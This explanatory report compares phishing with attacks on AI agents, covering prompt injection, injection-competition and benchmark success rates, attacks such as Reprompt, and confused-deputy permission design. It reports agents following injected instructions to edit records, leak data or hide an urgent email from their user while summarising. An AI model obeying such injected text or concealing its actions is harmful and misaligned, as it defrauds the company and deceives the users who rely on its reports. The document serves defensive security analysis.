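# How AI agents change a company's attack surface and risk, compared with phishing

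## Phishing, AI agents and the meaning of attack surface

Phishing is deceiving a person, by message or call, into giving up access, money or data. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a payment. Companies give agents access to mail, files, databases and payment systems, and much of the text agents read there comes from outside the company. An email can therefore lead to an action that previously required deceiving an employee.

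### Attack surface and initial access

A company's attack surface consists of all the points at which an outsider can put something into its systems or get something out. The glossary entry for *attack surface* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three things an attacker may try at such a point: to enter, to cause an effect, or to extract data. An attacker who never logs in to a company's network may still cause an effect there if a person or program inside acts on what the attacker sends. The attack surface includes web servers, login pages for remote staff, suppliers' software updates and inboxes.

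Initial access is an attacker's first foothold in a breach. *Initial Access*, part of the public ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists phishing alongside ten other routes. Attackers also exploit bugs in internet-facing software, tamper with products before delivery, or come in through a business partner that already has access. Sometimes they log in with the credentials of a real account, which may belong to a person or a service. Attackers who do this often don't need malware and are harder to detect. Some footholds last only until somebody changes a password.

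### How a phishing attack works

MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) defines phishing as social engineering (manipulating people rather than machines) delivered electronically. The message may carry an attachment or a link, come through a social media platform, or direct the victim to call a phone number. Attackers fake the sender's address or add the victim to an existing email thread. MITRE treats phishing as a way to gain access to systems. This report defines it slightly more broadly, since many deceptive messages are meant to get money directly.

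An attack on an employee's login usually starts with a message that the employee clicks on or replies to. The attacker then steals a password or session, logs in as the employee, moves to other accounts and systems, and finally commits theft or fraud. Attackers still usually seek logins. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) found that credential phishing was the main objective behind malicious payloads in the second quarter of 2026.

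A phishing attack can require many steps from its victim. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes each stage of a campaign that targeted more than 35,000 users in over 13,000 organisations between 14 and 16 April 2026. The email posed as an internal notice about a conduct case. The recipient had to open a PDF, click a link in it, pass a check for human visitors, press a button to review the documents, enter an email address, pass a second check, and sign in with Microsoft to book an appointment. Recipients who stopped at any of these seven steps kept their accounts safe. The sign-in page was genuine, but the attackers relayed the traffic between it and the victim and copied the token that a service issues after a successful login to keep the user signed in. The token gave them immediate access to the account, even where the company required a second login factor, unless that factor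 was phishing-resistant.

An earlier case from the energy sector, which Microsoft described in January 2026, shows what follows the theft. The first email came from the address of a trusted organisation, which the attackers had probably compromised beforehand. They later signed in as the employee from another internet address and created an inbox rule that deleted incoming mail, which helped keep the employee unaware. Then they sent more than 600 phishing emails to the employee's contacts inside and outside the company. When recipients wrote back to ask whether the message was real, the attackers answered and deleted the exchange. Colleagues who clicked became targets of the same attack. Changing the password would not have been enough to end the attack, so Microsoft advised the affected companies to also revoke active sessions, delete the inbox rules and undo any changes to the second login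 factor.

Fraud doesn't always require the victim's login. In business email compromise, criminals send a message that appears to come from a known source with a legitimate request, often from an account they have already broken into. The FBI's *Business email compromise* gives the example of an invoice from a regular vendor with an updated mailing address. In 2016, *Business E-mail Compromise*, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), was already warning of a scam aimed at firms that work with foreign suppliers or regularly pay by wire transfer. IC3 put the losses for 2025 at $3 billion. An outsider isn't allowed to change a supplier's payment details, so the attacker needs a clerk with that authority to do it.

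### How an agent works

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Without tools, a language model can only suggest steps, and the user has to carry them out, for example by opening the calendar and sending the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An office agent can use the same design. The program first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and the user's task. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.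 The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Suppose an agent is asked to handle the morning's mail. The model requests a mailbox search, and the program runs it and adds the messages to the prompt. The model's next request may be to look up a sender in the supplier database, and the one after that to send a reply. The text of the emails helps determine this sequence, which nobody fixed in advance. Any of those emails may be untrusted content, meaning text an outsider could have written or changed.

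Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also enlarges its attack surface. A plain model takes one input and returns one output, so filters on the input and output cover its attack surface. An agent keeps information between sessions, calls privileged tools and exchanges messages with other agents. This comparison somewhat overstates how secure chatbots are, because people do get past their filters, but a chatbot without tools cannot change a supplier's bank details.

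### Instructions and data in one stream

The weakness comes from joining the developer's prompt and the data into a single string before the model receives them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this basic operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt and d is the data. Nothing in the operation stops an outsider who controls part of d from putting instructions there.

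SQL injection is a similar problem in databases. An attacker enters a database command in a form field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models allow no equivalent remedy. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, with no inherent division between instructions and data. David C concluded that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should concentrate on limiting what a manipulated system can do.

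Developers try to mark the division with labels. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should have. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant. A separate label can mark the results of tool calls, which the model should use as information but never follow as instructions.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models follow the labels that mark where text came from. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When applied to injected text, the classifiers tended to identify the role the text sounded like, whatever its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion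 was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The label is therefore one of several clues to a passage's source, and the outsider who writes the passage controls many of the others.

Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model enters text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions sit in untrusted content, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. The applicant has no access to that system, and the recruiter does nothing careless. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the AI in place of the person. Indirect injection matters most for a company's attack surface because the attacker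 needs very little. According to Dehghantanha (2026) in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, the attacker typically needs to be able to supply input or host content, and anyone who can email the company can do that.

### How companies connect agents to their systems

A model needs an account to reach company systems such as a mailbox. Each account has permissions, meaning what its holder is technically able to read, change or send. With a delegated login, an employee signs in and consents to the agent acting for them. A company may instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. In both cases, the agent commonly presents an access token, which is data that a system accepts as proof of permission in place of a password.

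Phishers already try to get such tokens. The entry on deceptive links in MITRE's *Phishing* describes attackers who trick a user into approving a malicious application and then use the resulting token to act in the user's name. An agent holds tokens as part of its normal work, and Dehghantanha lists them, along with database passwords, among the assets at stake. But an attacker who can steer the agent does not need to steal them, because the agent becomes what security specialists call a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own legitimate authority.

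Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools published by other parties. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) set out the design. A developer who wants to make a data source available runs an MCP server, and the AI application connects to it as a client. Previously, every source needed its own custom connection. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits by July 2026, a fourfold rise that year. The version released that month tightened authorisation, the part of the protocol that controls who may use what.

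Tools that follow a shared standard can still be unsafe. Bolin notes that Codex confines only its own command-line tool to a restricted environment, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change the list of tools it offers during a conversation. Tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so whoever publishes a tool writes some of the text the model receives.

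### The supplier email

In a hypothetical case, a fraudulent email arrives in a manufacturer's accounts mailbox under the name of a regular parts supplier. The sender claims to have changed banks, gives a new account number and asks for an update before the next invoice falls due. In one version an accounts clerk reads the email, and in the other it reaches an AI agent that a manager has told to handle routine supplier requests. The agent has tools to read the mailbox, look up suppliers, edit their records and send mail.

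This kind of approach has already worked on an agent reading a mailbox. In 2025 outside researchers reported to OpenAI an attack on ChatGPT that arrived as an ordinary-looking business email. The email was meant to make the agent find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and submit them to an outside service. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the attack worked half the time in tests where the user had asked for broad research on the day's emails. OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the supplier case, the email is the source and the tool that edits records is the sink.

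| Step | With the clerk | With the agent | Human mistake needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | It gets through the mail filter | It gets through the same filter | In neither case |
| Reading | The clerk opens it | The agent retrieves it as part of its task | In neither case |
| Deception | The clerk takes the sender for the supplier | The model treats the sender's request as part of its task | **No longer** |
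| Checking | The clerk does not call the supplier on a known number | No check takes place unless the company has built one in | **No longer** |
| Changing the record | The clerk enters the new account number | The agent calls the editing tool | **No longer**, unless an employee must approve the change |
| Confirmation | The clerk replies to the sender | The agent sends the reply | **No longer** |
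| Payment | The company pays the next invoice into the attacker's account | The same | In both cases, if someone reviews payments; in neither, if they run automatically |

An approval step makes an attack depend on an employee again. OpenAI says that it often designs agents to ask for confirmation before important actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and it advises users to review the details. With such a step, the attack on the manufacturer would succeed only if someone approved the new account number without checking it. OpenAI also warns that very broad instructions make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. The manager's instruction to handle routine requests is quite broad.

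The manager and the IT staff had also decided earlier to let a program that reads strangers' email edit bank details. David C advises against giving a model that processes email from random outsiders access to privileged tools. It is fair to call the decision a human mistake, but the company makes it once, while setting up the agent, and every later email can exploit it.

If the attacker had wanted the contents of the mailbox, phishing would have required the clerk to click and sign in, and the attacker to log in afterwards with the stolen session. An agent is already signed in, so the attacker doesn't need those steps. However, the agent in this example gives the attacker less access than a stolen session, which opens everything the clerk's account can reach for as long as the session lasts, because the agent can do only what its four tools and its permissions allow.

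## Deceiving a person and deceiving an agent

A clerk who changes a supplier's bank details in response to a phishing email falsely believes that the supplier wrote it. An agent can make the same change without any belief about who sent the email, because the model receives the email and the manager's instructions in one stream of text. An attacker therefore has to write differently for an agent than for a clerk.

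Phishing works best when the email is about something the reader cares about. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed ten simulated phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation, sent to its staff. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the link in one about the vacation policy. An email about enrolling for benefits, a subject fairly similar to the vacation policy, got clicks from 7.6%.

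People who write prompt injections use some of the same pressure as phishers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) classified a large collection of attempts to hijack agents under 27 strategies. Promises of reward and threats of punishment were among the three most effective. Other successful attacks imitated the format of a model's own messages, which would mean nothing to a human employee. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify the source of a passage partly by how it sounds.

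### How often employees click

In the UC San Diego Health trial, 19,789 employees, excluding inactive accounts, received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation had randomly divided the staff into five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked landed on a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. In the fifth, the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an ordinary error page.

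Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With the ten emails weighted equally, the click rate was about 13.8% in the control group and 12.0% in the trained groups, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. The choice of email affected the click rate far more than training did.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the end of the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once and about 26% at least twice. One person clicked every time. Ho and colleagues conclude that a patient attacker could probably fool a large fraction of an organisation's staff.

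In this trial, a click counted as a failure. An attacker who wants a login usually needs more than a click, as in the seven-step campaign Microsoft described, so the figures overstate how many accounts a real attacker would have taken.

### How often injections succeed

In March 2026 Dziemian and colleagues reported on a public competition in indirect prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, for prizes totalling $40,000. In each scenario an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant could insert text at one fixed point in the material the agent would read next, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file.

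A successful attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and stay hidden from the user, except in seven of the 41 scenarios, which tested only the action. In the other 34, a judge scored the agent's final answer on criteria such as concealment. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A spoofed marketing email causes the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user has no reason to look further.

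Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents with office-style tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). Opus 4.5's rate was low partly because participants found a working attack in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its result. More capable models were slightly more resistant on average, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

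The participants could read the whole conversation before writing anything and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to work, and they warn that the rates don't measure how often attacks happen in the world.

Those 13 models date from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a newer Gray Swan benchmark built from 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

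Anthropic also ran tests that did not use a fixed list of attacks. For the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker that improves through practice, and had already let it practise on the same scenarios. The table shows Fable 5.1's results without and then with the detectors that Anthropic places around the model.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Without detectors | With detectors |
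|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | None, with a second check on the agent's actions |

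The same model can thus have an attack success rate of 0.1% or 57%, depending on who attacks it and how. A company that chooses a model for its resistance to attacks may also still be exposed through another model that answers in its place. When a request triggers one of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity content, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success.

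PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models, using long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. With five tries, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Fable 5.2. The margins of error run from about two to four points, so the exact order of these four is uncertain, but all four clearly did far better than the weakest model, Grok 4.5, where attacks succeeded in 91.4% of cases. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, but its results, like Anthropic's, show very large differences between models.

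A good score on direct prompt injection is a poor guide to how well an agent resists attacks that arrive by other routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 produced few failures when the attack came through the chat itself and more when it came through tools and outside content. A company's suppliers, customers and attackers can all write outside content that its agents read.

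### Recipients and attempts

The 30.8% click rate for the vacation email and the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 don't show that the agent is sixty times safer, because they measure different things. The first is the share of recipients who clicked, when each had received one email. The competition's rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the people making them could see what had failed and try again.

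Even within the competition, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could test an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and they submitted only about 67,600 of their 272,000 attempts. Successes were 12.8% of submissions, four times the published rate. The criteria for success also differed between phishing and the competition. An attack on an employee succeeded if the employee opened a link, whereas an attack on an agent succeeded only if the agent completed a harmful action, usually without revealing it.

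Retries can turn a low rate into a substantial risk. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39% after 100 attempts and exceeds 50% after 139. At 8.5% per attempt, it exceeds 50% after eight attempts.

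Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula then tends to overstate the danger. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, when it operated a screen without safeguards. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would make success almost certain after 25 tries, yet after 200 tries the figure was 78.6%. The likely explanation is that some scenarios gave way quickly and others never did. (78.6% is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later screen test has 14 scenarios.)

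Employees show the same pattern in a milder form, in that some click repeatedly and others hardly ever. In the UC San Diego Health trial, people clicked on roughly 12% of the emails they received. If each email had independently had that chance of being clicked, about 64% of employees would have clicked at least once in eight months, but 56% did.

A fair comparison would allow the attacker the same effort against a person and an agent, for instance a month of attempts against one company, and estimate the chance of at least one harmful result in each case. It would also account for the attacker being caught. Nobody has run that experiment with a clerk and an agent doing the same job. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and that real attackers typically don't know the details of the system they are attacking. But Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent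 may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a success rate below 1% matters.

### One email and 500 agents

An average also does not show how failures cluster. Suppose 500 employees receive the same phishing email and each has a 1.4% chance of clicking, the rate for email in Verizon's breach report. The expected number of clicks is seven (500 × 0.014). If the employees act independently, there will usually be between two and twelve clicks, and the chance that nobody clicks is below 0.1%.

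Suppose instead that 500 identical agents read the email and all react alike. There is a 98.6% chance that none of them follows the injected instruction and a 1.4% chance that all 500 do. The expected number is still seven, but this correlated failure makes an actual count of seven impossible.

The general case lies between these two. If ρ is the correlation between the reactions of any two recipients, the variance of the number who fall for the email is

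np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation here is 2.6 when the correlation ρ is 0 and about 59 when ρ is 1. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to about 19.

Whether the company should prefer the people or the agents depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs a single foothold will almost certainly get one from the 500 employees, but has only a 1.4% chance with the agents. However, a company that can clean up after seven compromised accounts may be unable to cope with 500, and repeated attempts make that outcome more likely. If an attacker sends fifty different emails, each with an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of taking over all 500 agents at least once is about 51%.

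Anthropic warns that one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, would compromise every agent that summarises it. That is close to the extreme case, and real agents vary more. They have different instructions and read different emails alongside the malicious one, and a model's output can change from one run to the next. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks often failed the second time, though they worked again in at least half of cases against the Claude and GPT models.

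Using models from several developers reduces the correlation, but not reliably. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. Attacks that had beaten the weaker models seldom worked on the stronger ones, and none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who gets past the most resistant model has a good chance against a company's other agents too. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

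Replication can multiply an agent's own mistakes in the same way, even without an attacker. But it also makes repairs easier, since a single update can protect all 500 agents, while 500 employees have to learn separately.

### Who notices

An employee who clicks on a phishing email may have second thoughts and call the IT department. Colleagues who weren't fooled by the same email can also report it. In a long study of phishing at a large company, published in 2022, Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave employees a button for reporting suspicious mail and found that the reports let the company detect new campaigns quickly. Among 500 employees, differences between people make it almost inevitable that someone will click, but also likely that someone will report the email.

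An agent's user mostly sees the final answer. A record of the tool calls usually exists, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its answer also met the criteria for hiding the attack. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its answer met those criteria about 24% of the time, so in most cases something in the answer could have alerted a careful reader.

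This also means the headline rates understate how often agents did harm. Opus 4.5's 0.5% corresponds to a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An agent's honest summary afterwards cannot prevent the loss from a stolen file or a completed payment, but it lets the company respond sooner.

Failed attempts also differ in whether the company finds out about them. An employee who suspects an email may forward it to the security team, but an agent that ignores an injected instruction may just finish its task. The company then will not learn of the attempt unless it has software that records it.

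### A click that hijacked Copilot

Some attacks use both a person and an agent. In January 2026 the security company Varonis published details of an attack on Microsoft Copilot that it named Reprompt. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own Copilot site, and Copilot treated instructions in the link as the victim's request. Because Copilot was already signed in as the victim, it could reach personal details, past conversations and information about recently opened files. It then sent the data in requests to a server the attacker controlled. According to Varonis, the attack could continue after the victim had closed the chat.

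Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies buy. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis published. Reprompt is therefore indirect evidence about companies, though employees sometimes use personal accounts on work machines.

The delivery was phishing in the usual sense, because somebody had to click a link. But the usual advice would not have helped much, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, no fake login page appeared, and the victim typed no password. The attacker needed nothing more from the victim after the click. In the conduct-case campaign from April, by contrast, the victim had six more chances to stop after opening the email's attachment.

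Reprompt would count as human error if incidents were sorted by whether a person clicked, and as an agent incident if they were sorted by which program misused its access. Both descriptions are accurate, and a company could have stopped the attack either by blocking the link or by limiting what Copilot may do with instructions that arrive in a link. EchoLeak, an earlier attack on the enterprise version of Copilot, needed no click, so it fits more clearly in the agent category.

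### Training staff and training models

Staff training at UC San Diego Health had only a small benefit because few people engaged with the material. Only people who clicked saw the training page, about 10% of recipients in a typical round. More than half of visits ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of the people who saw the material formally completed it. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that they may already have been more careful. Employees who had finished the organisation's compulsory annual security course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier.

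An earlier ETH Zurich study followed about 14,000 employees over 15 months and eight simulated phishing emails. Employees who received training after a click failed later tests more often than those who received none. A later, smaller study by Lain and colleagues found a slight improvement from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for further failures worked equally well. The benefit may come more from being reminded that phishing exists than from the lesson.

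Developers can train models in a way that has no real equivalent for staff, because a model can't cut its training short and every copy of the finished model has had the same training. Google DeepMind (2025) described fine-tuning Gemini, which means training the existing model further on selected examples. An automated system generated injections aimed at sensitive information, and the training rewarded Gemini for ignoring them and carrying on with the user's request.

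The additional training can have a large effect. SecurityWeek reported that an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises each attempt after seeing what failed, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario. The rate fell to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which had received the training. That drop of 46 percentage points is far larger than the 1.7 points from staff training, but the comparison makes the model look better than it is, because Gemini 2.0 had failed almost every time and Gemini 2.5 still failed more than half the time. Attacks that Dziemian and colleagues carried over from their competition succeeded 16% of the time against the later Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

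This progress does not automatically carry over to every new or larger model. In Anthropic's tests with the stronger coding attacker and no detectors, 91% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded when the model could reason before acting, compared with 19% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Meta trained SecAlign-70B, one of the models in the public competition, specifically to resist injection, but it still belonged to the group of open-weight models that were generally less robust. A company that changes models to improve its agents' work should therefore retest their resistance to injection.

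Training seems to help both employees and models most against familiar attacks. At UC San Diego Health, about 1.1% of trained employees clicked on an email about a login problem, compared with about 3.4% of the control group. For an email about vacation, the rate was about 31% with or without training. Similarly, attacks from a fixed list succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.1% of the time, but the rates were much higher when the attacker had practised on the test.

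### Mail filters and injection detectors

Companies can also stop the message before anybody reads it. UC San Diego Health had to set its mail system, Microsoft Office 365, to let the simulated phishing through. In two of the months, the setting was wrong for part of the control group, and Office 365 quarantined nearly all of the simulated phishing emails sent to them. The trial's click rates therefore apply only to emails that get past the filter. Real phishers put more effort into evading filters than a training supplier does, so this error probably makes the filter look better than it is, but it still shows that much of the protection takes place before an employee has to judge an email.

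An injection detector does a similar job for an agent. Before the model acts on the text that a tool returns, the detector checks that text for passages that resemble instructions. Its task is harder than a mail filter's in one respect, because a mail filter can use the sender's address, the reputation of a linked site and the type of attachment, while an injected instruction may consist of ordinary sentences on a legitimate website or in an email from a real customer. Similar sentences may also be legitimate when the user writes them.

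Developers therefore add other layers. Besides using detectors for Gemini, Google removes suspicious links, reminds the model about security, asks users for confirmation and tells them about attacks that Gemini has stopped. Anthropic pairs its detectors with a second classifier that examines the tool call the agent is about to make, so an attack has to get past one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. The browser tests, where no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, used both checks.

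Adaptive attackers have nevertheless beaten published defences, including detectors, with a reported attack success rate of zero. In the coding results in the table, detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 57% to 13% of attempts. But the attacker had 200 tries at each scenario and still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40, down from 38. A company that blocks a sender after the first detected attempt removes most of those tries, unless the attacker can easily return under another address.

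## Whose permissions an agent uses

Training and detectors make an agent less likely to follow an outsider's instructions, but some attacks still succeed. The harm they do depends on what the agent is allowed to do and whose permissions it is using.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

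The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Every component worked as its developers intended. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. The compiler needed the licence only for its statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for each request. Security specialists use the term "ambient authority" for permissions that apply whatever the reason for the request.

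An agent that reads the fraudulent supplier email and acts with the manager's access is in much the same position.

| | Hardy's compiler | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who misuses it | A customer | The sender of the email |
| What that person supplies | The name of a file | The text of an email |
| Authority it already has | A licence to write anywhere in SYSX | The manager's access to supplier records |
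| Purpose of that authority | Saving usage statistics | Handling genuine supplier requests |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write in SYSX | Whether the manager's account may edit supplier records |
| Damage | Lost billing records | Payments to the attacker's account |

The agent is easier to misuse than the compiler was. Tymshare's customer had an account on the machine, whereas anyone can email the manufacturer. The customer could choose only a file name, while an email can influence the agent's whole sequence of tool calls.

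Hardy considered having the compiler reject a list of file names, but somebody would have had to add every new sensitive file to the list, and some customers might have had good reason to write to SYSX. Tymshare instead added a command that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The customer would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, and could have passed one for the billing file only if they already had it.

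A company can apply this idea by giving an agent access to one supplier's record instead of the whole supplier database. That limits the damage, but the agent can still misuse the access it has. The compiler's programmers could specify that debugging output always used the customer's capability, but in an agent, the model chooses which permission to use for each purpose, and it bases that choice partly on the outsider's text. David C's article for the NCSC calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record's summary of the argument, the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models.

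A stricter rule would let the agent act on each message only with the authority of whoever wrote it. The attack would then fail, because the fraudulent supplier has no authority over the manufacturer's records. But genuine suppliers have none either, so the rule would also block the requests that the manager wants the agent to handle.

### Acting as the user

The simplest way to give an agent access is a delegated login. Microsoft calls this delegated access in its documentation for Agent 365, its system for managing agents. The agent can do only things that the employee is allowed to do and that the company also lets the agent do.

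An outsider who steers the agent can use that overlap. A manager's agent could expose contracts, customer files and years of correspondence. But an attacker who has already phished the manager's login has all of U, so the agent gives them no further access, though it may save them time by searching the manager's files.

The access log usually records the manager's account. Unless it also records which application made the request, investigators can't easily tell the agent's changes from the manager's own.

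### A service account of its own

With a service account, the agent has the same permissions whoever it is working for. This can be safer than delegated access, since an agent that processes invoices doesn't need to see everything its manager can see. It also keeps the agent's actions separate from those of employees in the log. However, the log doesn't show whose request or email led to an action, only that the agent's account took it.

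An attacker who steers the agent can use everything in A, so the benefit depends on the company keeping A small. Petri's *AI Agents vs. Identity* reports that such accounts often have too many permissions and too little monitoring. Companies also tend to leave them out of conditional access rules, which allow or block access based on factors such as device or location.

Some of these permissions may be much older than the agent. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* describes a team that spends two weeks deciding what a new agent may do and then installs it in an existing application. The agent runs as that application, so it can reach everything the application's service account and keys can reach, unless somebody changes the account's permissions to match the team's decisions. Convective is a consultancy that sells this sort of review, but the technical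 point is sound.

### A shared company agent

An agent shared by many employees may have more permissions than the people using it. It may run under a service account or its own user identity. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that helps developers throughout a company. An employee who can't open a code repository can ask this agent for the repository's contents, and the agent retrieves them with the company's credentials.

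An attacker who takes over that employee's account therefore also gains everything the agent can do that the employee can't. A junior employee's password might otherwise give access to very little, but an attacker can use it to question an agent with access to the whole company. Attackers can phish for a login and then use it to misuse the agent, so better protection of employees' logins would help against both.

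Microsoft's documentation warns that an agent with its own identity may use its full access to answer anyone who can interact with it, unless the company deploying it adds safeguards. Such an agent can also gain access over time as employees share files with it or forward emails to it, and it may later use that material when answering someone else.

A database's access log records the shared agent as the source of every request. To find out who asked, investigators need the agent's own conversation records and a way to match them to the database entries. Goel recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which make the agent act as the employee who is asking, with only that employee's permissions, and preserve the employee's name for an audit. But the company then has to manage many more tokens, and some tasks will fail because the employee lacks a permission the agent used to provide.

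### What investigators need to know

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on least privilege describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool an agent called, but not who authorised the action or whether it was within the agent's intended role. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource it accessed and the employee it was acting for, with a shared identifier that links the steps across systems.

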